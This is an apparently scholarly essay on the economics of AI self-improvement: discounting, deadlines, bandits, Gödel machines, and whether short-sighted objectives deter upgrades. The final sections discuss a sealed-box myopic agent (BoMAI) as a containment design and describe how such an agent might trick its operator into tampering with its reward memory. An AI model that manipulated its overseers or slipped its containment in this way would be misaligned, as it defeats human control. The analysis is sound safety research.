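
In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss a family of such puzzles. In one, a man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each evening he is offered two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. They argue that his mistake is to judge each offer alone, since its value depends on which later offers he will accept.

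A self-improving agent that follows this advice faces a different problem. If it predicts that it will start acting on some later day, it should keep improving until then. If it predicts that it will never start, it should start today, because any output is better than none. The same reasoning applies every day, so the prediction that it will never start is always wrong. No definite forecast of the agent's behaviour remains correct if the agent responds sensibly to it.

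An agent can avoid postponing forever by binding itself in advance. Arntzenius and colleagues show why an ordinary plan isn't enough. In their puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may safely take any finite number, but she must leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She could plan to stop after a million pieces, but at that point taking one more is still better than stopping. If she can't bind herself and believes that her present choice has no influence on later ones, they conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They attribute her misfortune to an "inability to self bind" rather than to irrationality. They also consider a version that replaces Eve with an endless series of advisers who each decide about one piece. Successive versions of a program that each decide whether to produce another are in a position close to that of the advisers.

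A program may be able to bind itself more easily than a person, for instance by deleting its training code on a set date, but it still has to choose the date. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that when for every option there is a better one, the question of what to do has no single answer. If the value of waiting has an upper limit, the program can pick a date late enough to come close to that limit. If there is no limit, it can only rank the dates, and a later one is always better.

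### A horizon that moves with the agent

Many planning programs use a receding horizon, meaning they look a fixed distance ahead, carry out the first step of the best plan they find, and then plan again. The agent's remaining time never shrinks, so the rule for a deadline gives the same answer every day.

Suppose an agent always looks *H* = 30 days ahead and can improve by *g* = 10% a day. Its best plan is to improve for 20 days and then act for 10, which would yield about 74 days' worth of present output, compared with 30 if it acted throughout. It spends the first day improving. The next morning the window has moved on by a day, so its best plan is again to improve for 20 days and then act for 10. The agent therefore keeps improving and never acts as long as *g* × *H* stays above 1.

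If *g* × *H* is below 1, the agent acts forever without improving, even if it will run for centuries. The archive program needs more than 30 hours to make up for the time it spends training, so if it always looks 24 hours ahead, it never trains. If it always looks 48 hours ahead, it plans one round of training and then 28 hours of transcription. But when the training ends, it again looks 48 hours ahead and plans another round. It never transcribes a page as long as another round would triple its speed again.

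With falling returns, a receding horizon works like a discount rate of 1/*H*. If each day of improvement adds a tenth of the original ability, an agent with a 30-day window improves for 20 days, until its ability has tripled, and only acts after that. If returns are constant, its designer can make it act by having it finish each 30-day plan before making the next. The agent then acts for 10 days in every 30, but it can't correct a plan partway through when circumstances change. A fixed deadline also makes the agent act, because the time left shrinks.

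Letting the window grow doesn't solve the problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls it somewhat appealing for an agent to look ahead about as far as it has already lived, and remarks that people seldom plan ahead for much longer than they have lived. Such an agent, if it could improve by 5% a year, would act until it was 20 years old, then improve itself forever.

### Putting off the upgrade until tomorrow

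Present bias can make an agent postpone improvement instead of action. Suppose an upgrade reduces the agent's reward by 1 on the day the agent makes it and adds 1.5 later, and the agent counts all reward after today at half its value. Upgrading today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so the agent declines. Upgrading tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 1.5) = 0.25, so the agent plans to do that. When tomorrow comes, the loss again counts in full and the agent puts the upgrade off for another day. This repeats every day, so the agent never upgrades even though it always plans to.

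An agent can keep postponing improvement even when it has a deadline. Suppose the same agent has 100 days to produce as much as it can, and one day of improvement would raise its output by 10%. It values improving today at 54.45, never improving at 50.5, and acting today and improving tomorrow at 54.9. It therefore postpones improvement every day until only 12 days remain, when improving tomorrow is no longer better than never improving. It never improves and produces 100 days' worth of output, instead of the 108.9 it would have produced by improving on the first day.

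In general, an agent that counts all later results at a fraction β of present ones starts an upgrade now, instead of one step later, only if β × *m* is greater than 1. This condition doesn't depend on the length of the delay *d* or on the remaining time. At β = 0.5, the agent puts off any upgrade that less than doubles its output, even if the upgrade would take a day and the agent had a thousand years. It would start the archive program's training at once, because that triples its speed.

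### Which discounting keeps a plan stable

A time-consistent agent still prefers today's plan when its later steps come due. Exponential discounting has this property. At γ = 0.99 a day, a reward gets about 0.90 times the weight of one that comes 10 days earlier, however far away the two rewards are, so their ranking doesn't change as they come closer. If an agent uses the same weights every day, *w*(*t*) for a reward *t* days away, its rankings stay the same only if *w*(*t* + *s*)/*w*(*t*) depends only on the gap *s*. Only discounts of the form γ^*t* meet this condition. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) give this as a reason for assuming exponential discounting in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*.

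Other weights can be consistent if they depend on a reward's date instead of its delay. With a fixed deadline, a result on a given date counts either in full or not at all, whenever the agent considers it. The age-based weight *k*^(−α) is also consistent, because a reward at age 20 counts 2^α times as much as one at age 40 whether the agent compares them at age 1 or age 19. A receding horizon is inconsistent because its weights depend on delay, so a date that gets no weight today can get full weight tomorrow. The agent with a 30-day window, which never acts, therefore has the same defect as the present-biased agent, which never improves.

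Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people's choices, is inconsistent in a more gradual way. Suppose the archive program values a page 5 hours away at half as much as one now, a page 10 hours away at a third, and a page 15 hours away at a quarter, and the archive never closes. Delaying the start of its 20-hour training by a moment gains some output now and loses three times as much 20 hours later. A page 20 hours away counts at a fifth, so the loss is only 0.6 of the gain, and the program should wait. By today's weights, the gain and loss from a further delay will be equal in five hours, so the best plan is to start training then. But when that time comes, the program measures the same weights from the new present, and the best plan is again to start five hours later.

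An exponential discounter can't get stuck in this way. It should start an upgrade now rather than a moment later if *m* × *e*^(−*rd*) > 1. This is also the condition for ever making the upgrade, so if the agent would plan to upgrade later, it should upgrade now.

### Predicting, binding and rewriting

Whether a present-biased agent improves can depend on whether it knows that it will keep postponing. Suppose the agent with 100 days and a one-day upgrade worth 10% correctly predicts its own later choices. With 22 days left, it would improve, because it knows that the upgrade won't seem worthwhile on any later day. With 23 days left, it would wait, knowing that it will improve the next day. With 33 days left, waiting would mean a delay of 11 days, which is too long, so it would improve immediately. Repeating this reasoning for earlier days shows that the agent would improve with 99 days left.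 It therefore delays the upgrade by one day and ends with 108.8 days' worth of output, whereas an agent that wrongly expects to follow its own plans never improves.

Foresight does not help with the upgrade that requires giving up 1 to gain 1.5, because the agent would refuse to improve today even if it knew that it would otherwise never improve. It can benefit only by forcing its later self to act, and it would give up as much as 0.25 today to make sure that it improves tomorrow. It could do this by scheduling the upgrade in a way it can't cancel, or by giving another program control of its schedule.

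The agent could also rewrite its own discounting. Today's agent gives tomorrow and the day after equal weight, so it approves of a version that will still weigh them equally when tomorrow comes, rather than giving each new day extra weight. It doesn't approve of a version that is patient today, because that version would make the upgrade at once, which today's agent values at −0.25.

The agent may also put off rewriting its discounting. Suppose one such upgrade becomes available each day and lapses if the agent doesn't take it. Rewriting today instead of tomorrow gains the agent one more upgrade, worth 0.25 to it now, but the effort of rewriting counts in full instead of at half. The agent will therefore rewrite today only if the effort is less than 0.5. A present-biased agent makes easy changes to its discounting and postpones harder ones, even though all its later plans depend on them.

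### Impatient agents that can change themselves

An impatient agent with exponential discounting has consistent preferences over time. Tětek and colleagues study an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. They call it impatient if its discount factor γ is smaller than the correct one, γ\*, and they bound how much value it can lose as measured with γ\*. The bound is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. A perfect optimiser picks the best policies by its own γ, and its later versions have no reason to undo that choice or adopt a more patient policy, which would look worse to them.

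The loss can still be very large. If *k* is the number of steps after which the agent counts a reward at half, the bound for γ close to 1 is approximately

(2γ\*^*k* − 1)/(1 − γ\*).

A choice between two plans shows how this loss arises. The first plan gives a reward of 1 at each of the next *k* steps and nothing afterward. The second gives nothing for *k* steps and 1 at every step after that. Suppose *k* is just large enough that the impatient agent takes the first plan. The formula above then gives the difference between the plans' values under the correct discount factor, γ\*. With γ\* = 0.999 and γ = 0.99, *k* is 69 and the agent can lose about 87% of the greatest possible total. With γ = 0.998, it can lose about 41%. The first *k* steps of the second plan are like a period of preparation, so an impatient agent may lose most of what it could have achieved by refusing to prepare.

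Self-modification does more harm to agents that are slightly careless. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose choices fall short of the best discounted total by at most ε, measured from the start. Because a mistake many steps later counts for very little at the start, a policy that is disastrous by then can still fall within ε. The possible loss at step *t* grows as ε/γ^(*t*−1) until the agent can lose everything it could have gained. With ε = 0.01, that takes about 917 steps at γ = 0.99 but only about 67 at γ = 0.9. Heavier discounting therefore speeds up the damage that careless self-modification can do, although it causes no damage by itself.

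These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that agents need not do this badly. Their model also assumes that an agent can change its policy instantly and without effort, and that no change makes it more capable. The theorem shows that an impatient agent that discounts exponentially has no reason to make itself more patient, but not how much it would invest in greater ability. It also doesn't cover present-biased agents, for which the ability to rewrite themselves can determine whether they ever improve.

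## When the gain from improving is uncertain: exploring, thinking longer and searching for upgrades

The archive program knew in advance that 20 hours of training would triple its speed. Agents rarely know this much before they improve themselves. They may have to use a new method to find out whether it is any good, or spend hours looking for an upgrade that doesn't exist. What they learn helps only with the work that remains, so the time left still matters.

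### Trying an unfamiliar method

Suppose some pages in the archive have water damage, and the program either reads such a page correctly or fails. Its usual method succeeds with a known probability *s*. A new method has an unknown probability of success, and the program considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Statisticians call the choice between them a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, quotes Peter Whittle, who described the central conflict as "information versus immediate payoff".

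If one damaged page is left, the program should try the new method only if *s* is below 1/2, the new method's average. If two are left, the first attempt also helps the program decide how to read the second page. After a success, the program should expect the new method to work two-thirds of the time, and after a failure, one-third. If *s* lies between these values, the program should keep the new method after a success and return to the old one after a failure. Starting with the new method then yields 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × *s* correct pages on average, compared with 2*s* for the old method, so the new method is worth trying if *s* is below 5/9 (about 0.556). This limit rises to 13/22 (about 0.591) with three pages left and to about 0.616 with four.

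If damaged pages keep arriving forever and the program discounts later ones, the limit is the new method's Gittins index. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines this as the fixed reward per step that would make an agent indifferent between taking it and trying the uncertain option, with the freedom to switch to the fixed reward later. Published tables give the new method an index of 0.621 at a discount factor of 0.75 and 0.703 at 0.9. Goodman (2009), in *Lecture 5*, gives the rule of thumb that planning for *T* periods corresponds to a discount factor of about 1 − 1/*T*. The rule works well here, since a discount factor of 0.75 corresponds to four periods, and the limit with four pages left is 0.616, close to the index of 0.621.

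Edwards bounds the index with two easier calculations. The lower bound assumes that the agent learns only from the first attempt and then keeps whichever method looks better. For the new method, this bound is (3 − γ)/(6 − 3γ), which is 0.60 at γ = 0.75 and 0.64 at γ = 0.9. The upper bound assumes that a single attempt reveals the new method's success rate exactly. It is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), or 0.67 and 0.76 for the same values of γ. A program with γ = 0.9 should therefore never try the new method if its usual one works more than 76% of the time.

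The index exceeds an option's average by an amount that shrinks as evidence accumulates. Weber gives an example with two drugs at a discount factor of 0.9. By his table, a drug that has worked once in three trials has an index of 0.5163, and a drug that has worked five times in eleven has an index of 0.5156. A doctor with this discount factor should prefer the less tested drug, although its expected success rate is 40% and the other's is 46%. (Weber prints slightly different averages, because his table counts the starting belief as one success and one failure and his averages do not.)

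Gittins proved that with any number of independent options, an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always choosing the one with the highest index. The agent can work out each index without considering the other options, but this takes computing time too. Edwards's software needed just over four minutes to calculate 5,151 values. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains that programs have to approximate the index because an option can build up infinitely many different records of success and failure.

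The theorem does not hold for deadlines in general. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) explains that every proof depends on an endless future and a constant discount factor. Under these conditions, an option that the agent leaves alone today is as promising tomorrow, because the future looks the same from every date. Under a deadline, each hour spent on one option leaves less time to profit from what the agent might learn about another. In one of the paper's examples, the index favours an option once its expected reward passes 0.082, but the agent should choose it only above 0.116. The loss is often small, however. In tests with two options and short horizons, agents following the index behaved almost exactly like agents following the best policy.

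### Where exploring and improving differ

Exploring and improving both give up some output now for more later, and both become pointless as the end approaches. The Gittins index also gives the earlier rule for a single upgrade. Weber defines the index as the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that an agent can get from an option by choosing when to stop. Suppose one option is to train for *d* steps, which yields nothing, and then produce *m* per step forever. The discounted reward is γ^*d* × *m*/(1−γ) and the discounted time is 1/(1−γ), so the index is γ^*d* × *m*. Acting with present ability yields 1 per step, so its index is 1. The agent should therefore train if γ^*d* × *m* exceeds 1.

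This works because the example treats the training and the faster work as one option. A general upgrade increases the reward from every other option, which violates the requirement in Gittins's theorem that an option stay the same while the agent isn't using it. If the archive program trains once and then reads all its collections faster, the training itself produces no reward, so its index is zero. A program that always chose the option with the highest index would therefore never train.

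Exploring also doesn't make an agent better at reading damaged pages. It can only reveal which of the available methods is best, so no method's index can exceed 1, which means success every time. The formulas for compounding put no such limit on ability. If the agent's improvement rate stays above its discount rate, the option of training and then working has an infinite index, and the agent postpones acting forever.

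Exploring also usually produces some output. On its first attempt with the new method, the program reads half a page on average, only a twentieth of a page less than with a usual method that has *s* = 0.55. Twenty hours of training take up time in which the program could have read 200 pages, whether or not the training works.

An agent that doubts its training will work should therefore compare that full cost with the chance of success. Suppose training triples the program's speed with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With remaining time *T*, training is better on average if

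*p* > *d*/[(*T* − *d*)(*m* − 1)].

With 100 hours left, a 12.5% chance of success is enough to justify trying to improve. The required chance rises to 50% with 40 hours left and 100% with 30. With no deadline and a discount rate of 1% an hour, it is 11%. A long future justifies attempts that will probably fail, because a failure loses 20 hours while a success benefits the program for the rest of its life.

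The program could first run a short pilot to learn whether the training will work. The value of information is the expected result of choosing with it minus the expected result of choosing without it. Without a pilot, with 100 hours left and a 10% chance that training works, the program should start transcribing, which yields 1,000 pages. If it could learn at once whether training works, its expected output would be 0.1 × 2,400 + 0.9 × 1,000, or 1,140 pages, so the value of the information is 140 pages. Each hour of the pilot reduces expected output by 12 pages, so a conclusive pilot is worthwhile if it takes less than about 12 hours.

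| Chance that training works | Best choice without a pilot | Value of knowing, in pages | Longest worthwhile pilot, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Transcribe | 70 | 6 |
| 12.5% | Either | 175 | 14 |
| 50% | Train | 100 | 5 |
| 90% | Train | 20 | 1 |

The pilot is most useful when the program has no reason to prefer either choice, and it is no use when its result can't change what the program does. For example, if the archive closes in 24 hours, the program shouldn't train even if training is certain to work, so it doesn't need a pilot.

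### Thinking longer

Thinking longer about a single decision is the smallest kind of improvement, because it usually benefits only that decision. The value of a computation is the expected gain from taking the action the agent would choose afterward instead of the one it would choose now, minus whatever is lost by taking the time to think.

Suppose the program has a 60% chance of guessing a smudged word correctly, and ten more seconds of computing would raise this to 80%. At 10 pages an hour and 300 words a page, it could transcribe about eight other words in that time. The extra computing adds only a fifth of a correct word on average, so it is worthwhile only if the smudged word matters at least as much as 42 ordinary ones, as a surname in a parish register might. But if the smudged word is an abbreviation and the program can remember the answer, the ten seconds are also worthwhile if the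 abbreviation occurs at least 42 times in the remaining pages. Thinking whose result an agent can reuse is self-improvement in the ordinary sense, and its value again depends on how much work is left.

Weighing every computation in this way would itself take time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace the idea of accounting for the time that deliberation takes to I. J. Good in 1971, and credit Russell and Eric Wefald with a general method for quickly estimating how a computation would affect what an agent intends to do. They regard such methods as useful approximations, but point out that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than the decision itself. They propose judging whole programs instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has higher expected performance in its environment. For example, the best chess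 program for a small computer is bounded-optimal even if it plays many poor moves.

Russell and Subramanian find such programs for a simple case. An agent faces separate decisions one after another, and for each it can run any of several procedures. The procedures differ in how long they take and in their quality, which is the expected value of the action they recommend. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

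If the agent knows the deadline, it should run only the best procedure that will finish in time, which is the middling one for a deadline of 6 seconds and the slow one for 10 seconds. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the answer by a fixed amount, it should run the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total loss. At a loss of 0.05 a second, the slow procedure is best, with a net value of 0.35. The agent gains nothing from having an early answer ready in either case.

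If the agent doesn't know the deadline, an early answer may be useful. Russell and Subramanian assume that a signal announces the deadline when it comes, and that the agent then gives the best answer it has. They show that there is always a best program that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality and running time. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Running the quick procedure and then the middling one has an expected value of 0.25, the same as running the middling one alone, because the chance of an early answer exactly makes up for delaying the middling one by two seconds.

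In other cases, a sequence is better. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its performance also hardly changed when arrival times became more variable. Such a sequence is useful to a self-improving agent when only the best single answer counts and the deadline is uncertain, but not when the agent has an accumulating goal and a certain deadline.

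Russell and Subramanian leave out deadlines that come without a signal, when an agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". Their example is an author who keeps revising a paper while a rival may publish first. An answer of quality *q* counts only if the agent gives it in time, so with a constant hazard rate *h*, the agent should keep thinking while *q* grows by a larger proportion per second than *h*. The same test applies to an improvement rate *g*. For a network in the mail sorter, quality after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*^(−0.9*t*). If the deadline comes after 10 seconds on average, the agent should think for about 2.6 seconds and can expect a quality of 0.70. With a signal, it could think until the deadline and expect 0.90. An agent that can be stopped without warning should therefore think and improve less than one that will get a warning.

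An agent may know too little about its deadline to assign probabilities. For this case, Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program that runs the best program for a deadline of one unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program for any particular deadline or distribution of deadlines, provided that a signal announces when time is up. Without the faster machine, the fourfold loss of speed matters little when quality levels off, as the mail sorter's does, but it would matter a great deal for an agent whose ability compounds. If ability grows at 10% a day, the best plan for 100 days yields about 81,000 days' worth of the original output. At a quarter of the speed, the agent can achieve only as much as the best plan for 25 days, which is about 45 days' worth.

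### Why a faster mind must have a clock to beat

The value of thinking faster depends on whether the world changes while the agent thinks. In the usual mathematical model, an agent observes something and chooses an action, and the environment stays the same until the agent acts, however long the choice takes. AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, fits this model. If an agent in such a model can compute the best action before each step, a faster processor changes neither its actions nor its rewards, so the agent would place no value on even a thousandfold increase in speed.

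In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) discusses how an agent embedded in the real world evaluates increases to its limited computing resources. He proposes agents that model themselves as well as their environment, so that they can estimate what more resources would do for them. Omohundro and Bostrom assumed that an agent would see the benefit of thinking faster, but an agent cannot see it if its model of the world leaves out its own computing time.

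Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by letting time pass during a computation. Their machine executes a limited number of instructions in each step, and the agent may do nothing in the outside world while it works. They observe that a perfect chess player that ignores computing time will lose on the clock.

The value of faster hardware depends on whether the agent is under time pressure. Suppose the agent doubles its hardware speed, so that the three procedures take 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. With a deadline equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 10 seconds, the value of the best program rises from 0.25 to 0.455 per decision, a gain factor of 1.82. By the rule for a fixed deadline, the upgrade is then worthwhile if the remaining time is more than about 2.2 times as long as the upgrade takes. If the environment waited for the agent instead, the agent would run the slow procedure every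 time and get 0.7 on either machine. The gain factor would be 1, so no remaining time would be long enough to justify the upgrade.

### Searching for an upgrade that may not exist

An agent often has to find an upgrade before it can make it. Suppose each hour of searching gives the archive program a 5% chance of finding the only tool that would triple its speed. An hour of searching then raises its speed by 10% on average, so the rule *g* × *T* > 1 applies with an expected *g* of 10% an hour. With 100 hours available, the program should search until it finds the tool or has 10 hours left.

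If the program initially thinks there is only a 50% chance that the tool exists, each hour of fruitless searching should lower that estimate. It should give up after about 34 hours, when the estimate has fallen to about 15%. With this plan it transcribes about 1,460 pages on average, compared with 1,000 if it starts transcribing at once. Doubt about whether an upgrade exists therefore works like a falling improvement rate.

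Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, takes a stricter approach, in which an agent changes itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and runs a proof searcher alongside it. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its assumptions about its environment, and its utility function, which is usually the total reward it can expect from the present until the end of its life.

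The proof searcher tests short programs that generate proofs. Each program may propose new code for the machine and try to prove what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem. The theorem always states that switching to the new code at a given time has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine checks that it can still switch by that time, then switches. The new code may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

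The machine's utility depends on its remaining lifetime and the resources its computing uses, and its clock advances with every hardware cycle. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that will live for 100 years and could spend 10 of them building faster hardware. By the rule for a fixed deadline, it should do so if the new hardware raises its output by more than a ninth. In another example, it is 8 in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine should make a small change to its plans that gets it to the shop in time, and leave working out the best route for another day.

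A long lifetime also makes some proofs easier to find. The machine doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of making a change or not making it, only show which is higher. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible fraction of the machine's lifetime, a short proof may be enough. Near the end of its lifetime, the machine would have to account for that time more exactly.

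### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that any change the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", which he defines as having higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative later. The proof is short because the target theorem already compares making the change now with continuing to search. If the machine could expect to gain more by waiting for a better rewrite, the target theorem would be false and, if the axioms are consistent, the machine couldn't prove it.

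The simple test *g* × *T* > 1 can miss the value of groundwork. A Gödel machine addresses this weakness because it evaluates a change by everything that follows from it, including later changes that it makes possible. But the machine has to prove that the groundwork will be useful, and an agent entering an unfamiliar field seldom has axioms strong enough for that.

Despite its name, the guarantee is only that switching to the new code is better than continuing to search, according to these axioms and with this searcher. The new code may not be the best possible. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful change is useful. It also has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments it will never prove any target theorem. He argues that people could do no better there. This is less convincing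 for improvements that people adopt without proof because they have worked in the past.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's suggested searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of its time that falls exponentially with the program's length. If some program would find the proof in *f* steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of *f*, where the constant depends on that program's length and can be enormous. For example, if the program consists of 20 instructions from a set of 10, the searcher gives it one part in 10^20 of its time. A proof that takes the program a thousand steps could then take the searcher around 10^23, which is about three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber ends by asking which useful theorems to supply as axioms, so that the machine won't have to discover them.

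Schmidhuber also does not specify what share of its time the machine should spend on the proof search. The designer chooses the initial division between searching and acting, and the machine can change it like any other part of its code. Schmidhuber calls this change one of the simplest possible improvements. But the machine must first prove that the new division is better, so it keeps the designer's choice until it finds a proof.

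Searching for upgrades can lose more output than it gains. Suppose the archive program is a Gödel machine with 100 hours to live and spends half its time searching for proofs, so it transcribes five pages an hour instead of ten. After 90 hours it finds a rewrite that raises its speed to 30 pages an hour and ends the search. The switch is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, yet the program transcribes only 750 pages, compared with 1,000 if it had never searched. It would have to find the rewrite in its first 80 hours to transcribe more than that. The theorem compares only the futures open to the machine at the moment of switching, so it leaves out the time already spent searching.

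The program looking for a tool gave up automatically after 34 hours. A machine that finds nothing keeps searching until it proves that it should stop, because ending the search would be another rewrite. That proof can be easy if the greatest reward comes from pressing one lever as fast as possible forever. The machine may then delete its proof searcher along with most of its other software and, like Bostrom's sea squirt, do better by becoming less capable. In richer environments, Schmidhuber expects the machine to speed up parts of the search more often than to abandon it.

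An agent could also try changes without proving anything and keep the ones that work. Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* did this by undoing changes to a learning program unless the program had earned reward faster since making them. He considers proof more powerful, because testing how a program will behave over a whole lifetime would use up the lifetime. An agent that measures its results over a short trial avoids this problem but risks keeping changes that help only at first. Trials also take time, so the deadline limits how much testing the agent can do as well as how much it can improve.

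## Whether short-sighted objectives remove the incentive

An upgrade is useful only for the work that comes after it, so someone who doesn't want an AI to improve itself might make it short-sighted. The argument is that self-improvement reduces output now and increases it later, and a short-sighted agent gives later results no weight. It would therefore count only the lost output and would not improve itself.

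The rule for a single upgrade gives the same result in the extreme case. An agent should spend *n* steps on an upgrade if γ^*n* × *m* exceeds 1, and at γ = 0 that product is zero for any upgrade that takes at least one step. If a step is an hour, the archive program wouldn't give up one hour of transcription to become a million times as fast. But people use the word "myopic" for several kinds of system, and the argument doesn't apply equally well to all of them.

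### Four designs that go by the name

An agent with γ = 0 counts only the reward for its current step. It may run for years, but it never gives up reward in one step to get more in a later one.

An agent with a short deadline counts every result in full until the deadline and nothing after it. Whether it improves itself first depends on how short the deadline is. The archive program starts transcribing at once if it has 24 hours, and trains first if it has 31.

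An episodic agent counts all the reward in its current episode, which might be a conversation, a game or a day's work, and then begins another episode with a new deadline. This is much less restrictive than a single short deadline if the agent keeps its abilities from one episode to the next. Suppose the archive program works in episodes of 48 hours. Its best plan in each is to train for 20 hours, which triples its speed, and then transcribe for 28. It never counts a page beyond the current episode, yet after ten episodes it is about 59,000 times as fast as at the start, provided each round of training still triples its speed.

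Myopic training, in which developers reward a system only for immediate results, may still produce a system that pursues distant ones. Whether it does is an empirical question.

### Upgrades that pay off within the horizon

A short-sighted agent may still have an incentive to improve itself, because the benefits can arrive within its horizon. If an upgrade takes time *d* and multiplies the agent's rate of output by *m*, it is worthwhile under a deadline *T* when *T* exceeds *dm*/(*m* − 1). For a given *m*, the choice therefore depends on the ratio of the horizon to the delay. An upgrade that takes one minute and raises output by 1% is worthwhile for any horizon longer than 101 minutes.

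Even with a one-day horizon, a fast system can do better by improving itself before acting. Suppose a program writes and tests code 100 times as fast as a person, and a person working on the program could raise its ability by 10% a day. In a 24-hour episode, the program has the equivalent of 100 such days. Its best plan is to improve itself for about 21.5 hours, until it is about 5,000 times as able as it was at the start, and act for the last 2.5.

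Thinking quickly doesn't help with upgrades that have to wait for the outside world. If a training run takes 20 hours however fast the program thinks, a program with a 24-hour episode should skip it. If specialised chips take at least a month to make, as Turchin estimates, an agent with a day-long horizon could not get them in time. Short horizons therefore deter new hardware much better than they deter quick changes to software. To deter both, a designer has to make the horizon too short for even the quickest worthwhile upgrade, which requires knowing what upgrades the agent could find.

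Even an agent with γ = 0 can have an incentive to improve itself first, because a step can be long. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. If the archive program hands in its pages once a week and is rewarded then, the whole week is a single step. The program should then train first, since the pages it loses by training and the pages it gains afterward count toward the same reward.

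An agent with a single job of known length prefers the quickest plan however heavily it discounts the future, so it improves itself first if that finishes the job sooner. This preference disappears only if the discount factor γ is exactly zero. The agent is then indifferent between the plans until it can finish the job in one step, so its earlier choices depend on how its designers had it break ties.

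### Improvement without an incentive

An agent can also become more capable without valuing the improvement. If the archive program transcribes whatever yields the most pages this hour, and practice raises its speed by 2% a day, it will be more than seven times as fast after 100 days. Making it myopic stops it from choosing harder registers in order to learn from them, but it still learns from the easy ones.

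Other people may improve the agent too, by retraining it or giving it better tools, even if nothing in its goals favours this. They may also offer it rewards for improving itself. *Non-myopia stories*, a post that collects explanations of how an AI might become far-sighted, gives an example of such a trade. A stamp-collecting AI cares only about today's stamps, and someone offers it stamps today if it can guarantee payment tomorrow. The AI then makes sure the money will be in the account tomorrow, although it doesn't care about tomorrow. In the same way, a patient buyer could get a myopic archive program to train by offering more than the 10 pages' worth of reward it would give up each hour.

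A short horizon stops an agent from improving itself for the sake of later gains, but the agent will still improve itself whenever someone makes that the action with the highest immediate reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded by the page and writes fewer than 11 pages an hour, an operator who controls the reward can get it to train by counting an hour of training as 11 pages. If the agent's task is to write better training software, the operator is in effect already rewarding self-improvement.

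### A myopic agent in a sealed room

Fast agents are a problem for episodic designs because they can fit many upgrades into a short episode. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose a physical barrier that makes some actions useless within an episode, however fast the agent thinks. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions to maximise total reward for the current episode.

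Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The agent can therefore affect the outside world only through an operator who leaves after all the rewards are final. Any computers or money it acquired outside would come too late to increase its reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any power the agent sought would be "bounded in scope to within the box", and present this as an exception to the thesis that capable agents tend to seek power.

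BoMAI also shows that an agent can become more capable without valuing the improvement. In some episodes, a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns by watching. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a limit of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the mentor takes over less and less often. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. An agent that maximised only the current episode's reward would have no reason to hand over an episode to learn, so BoMAI does this only because its designers wrote the rule.

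The box isn't enough, because the agent acts on what it has learned to believe about the box. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then see a benefit in tricking the operator into starting something, once outside the room, that would alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all of the agent's experience equally well.

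Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the agent's starting beliefs. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts observations and rewards. Its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the program may use during an episode. Memory use between episodes is unlimited. A hypothesis that models the outside world as frozen during an episode can calculate outside events after the episode ends. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current rewards must calculate them during the episode, which should take more memory and so lower its starting weight.

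The safety theorem states that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with "benign" hypotheses approaches 1. A benign hypothesis treats the reward as independent of any outside event the agent causes during that episode. The theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

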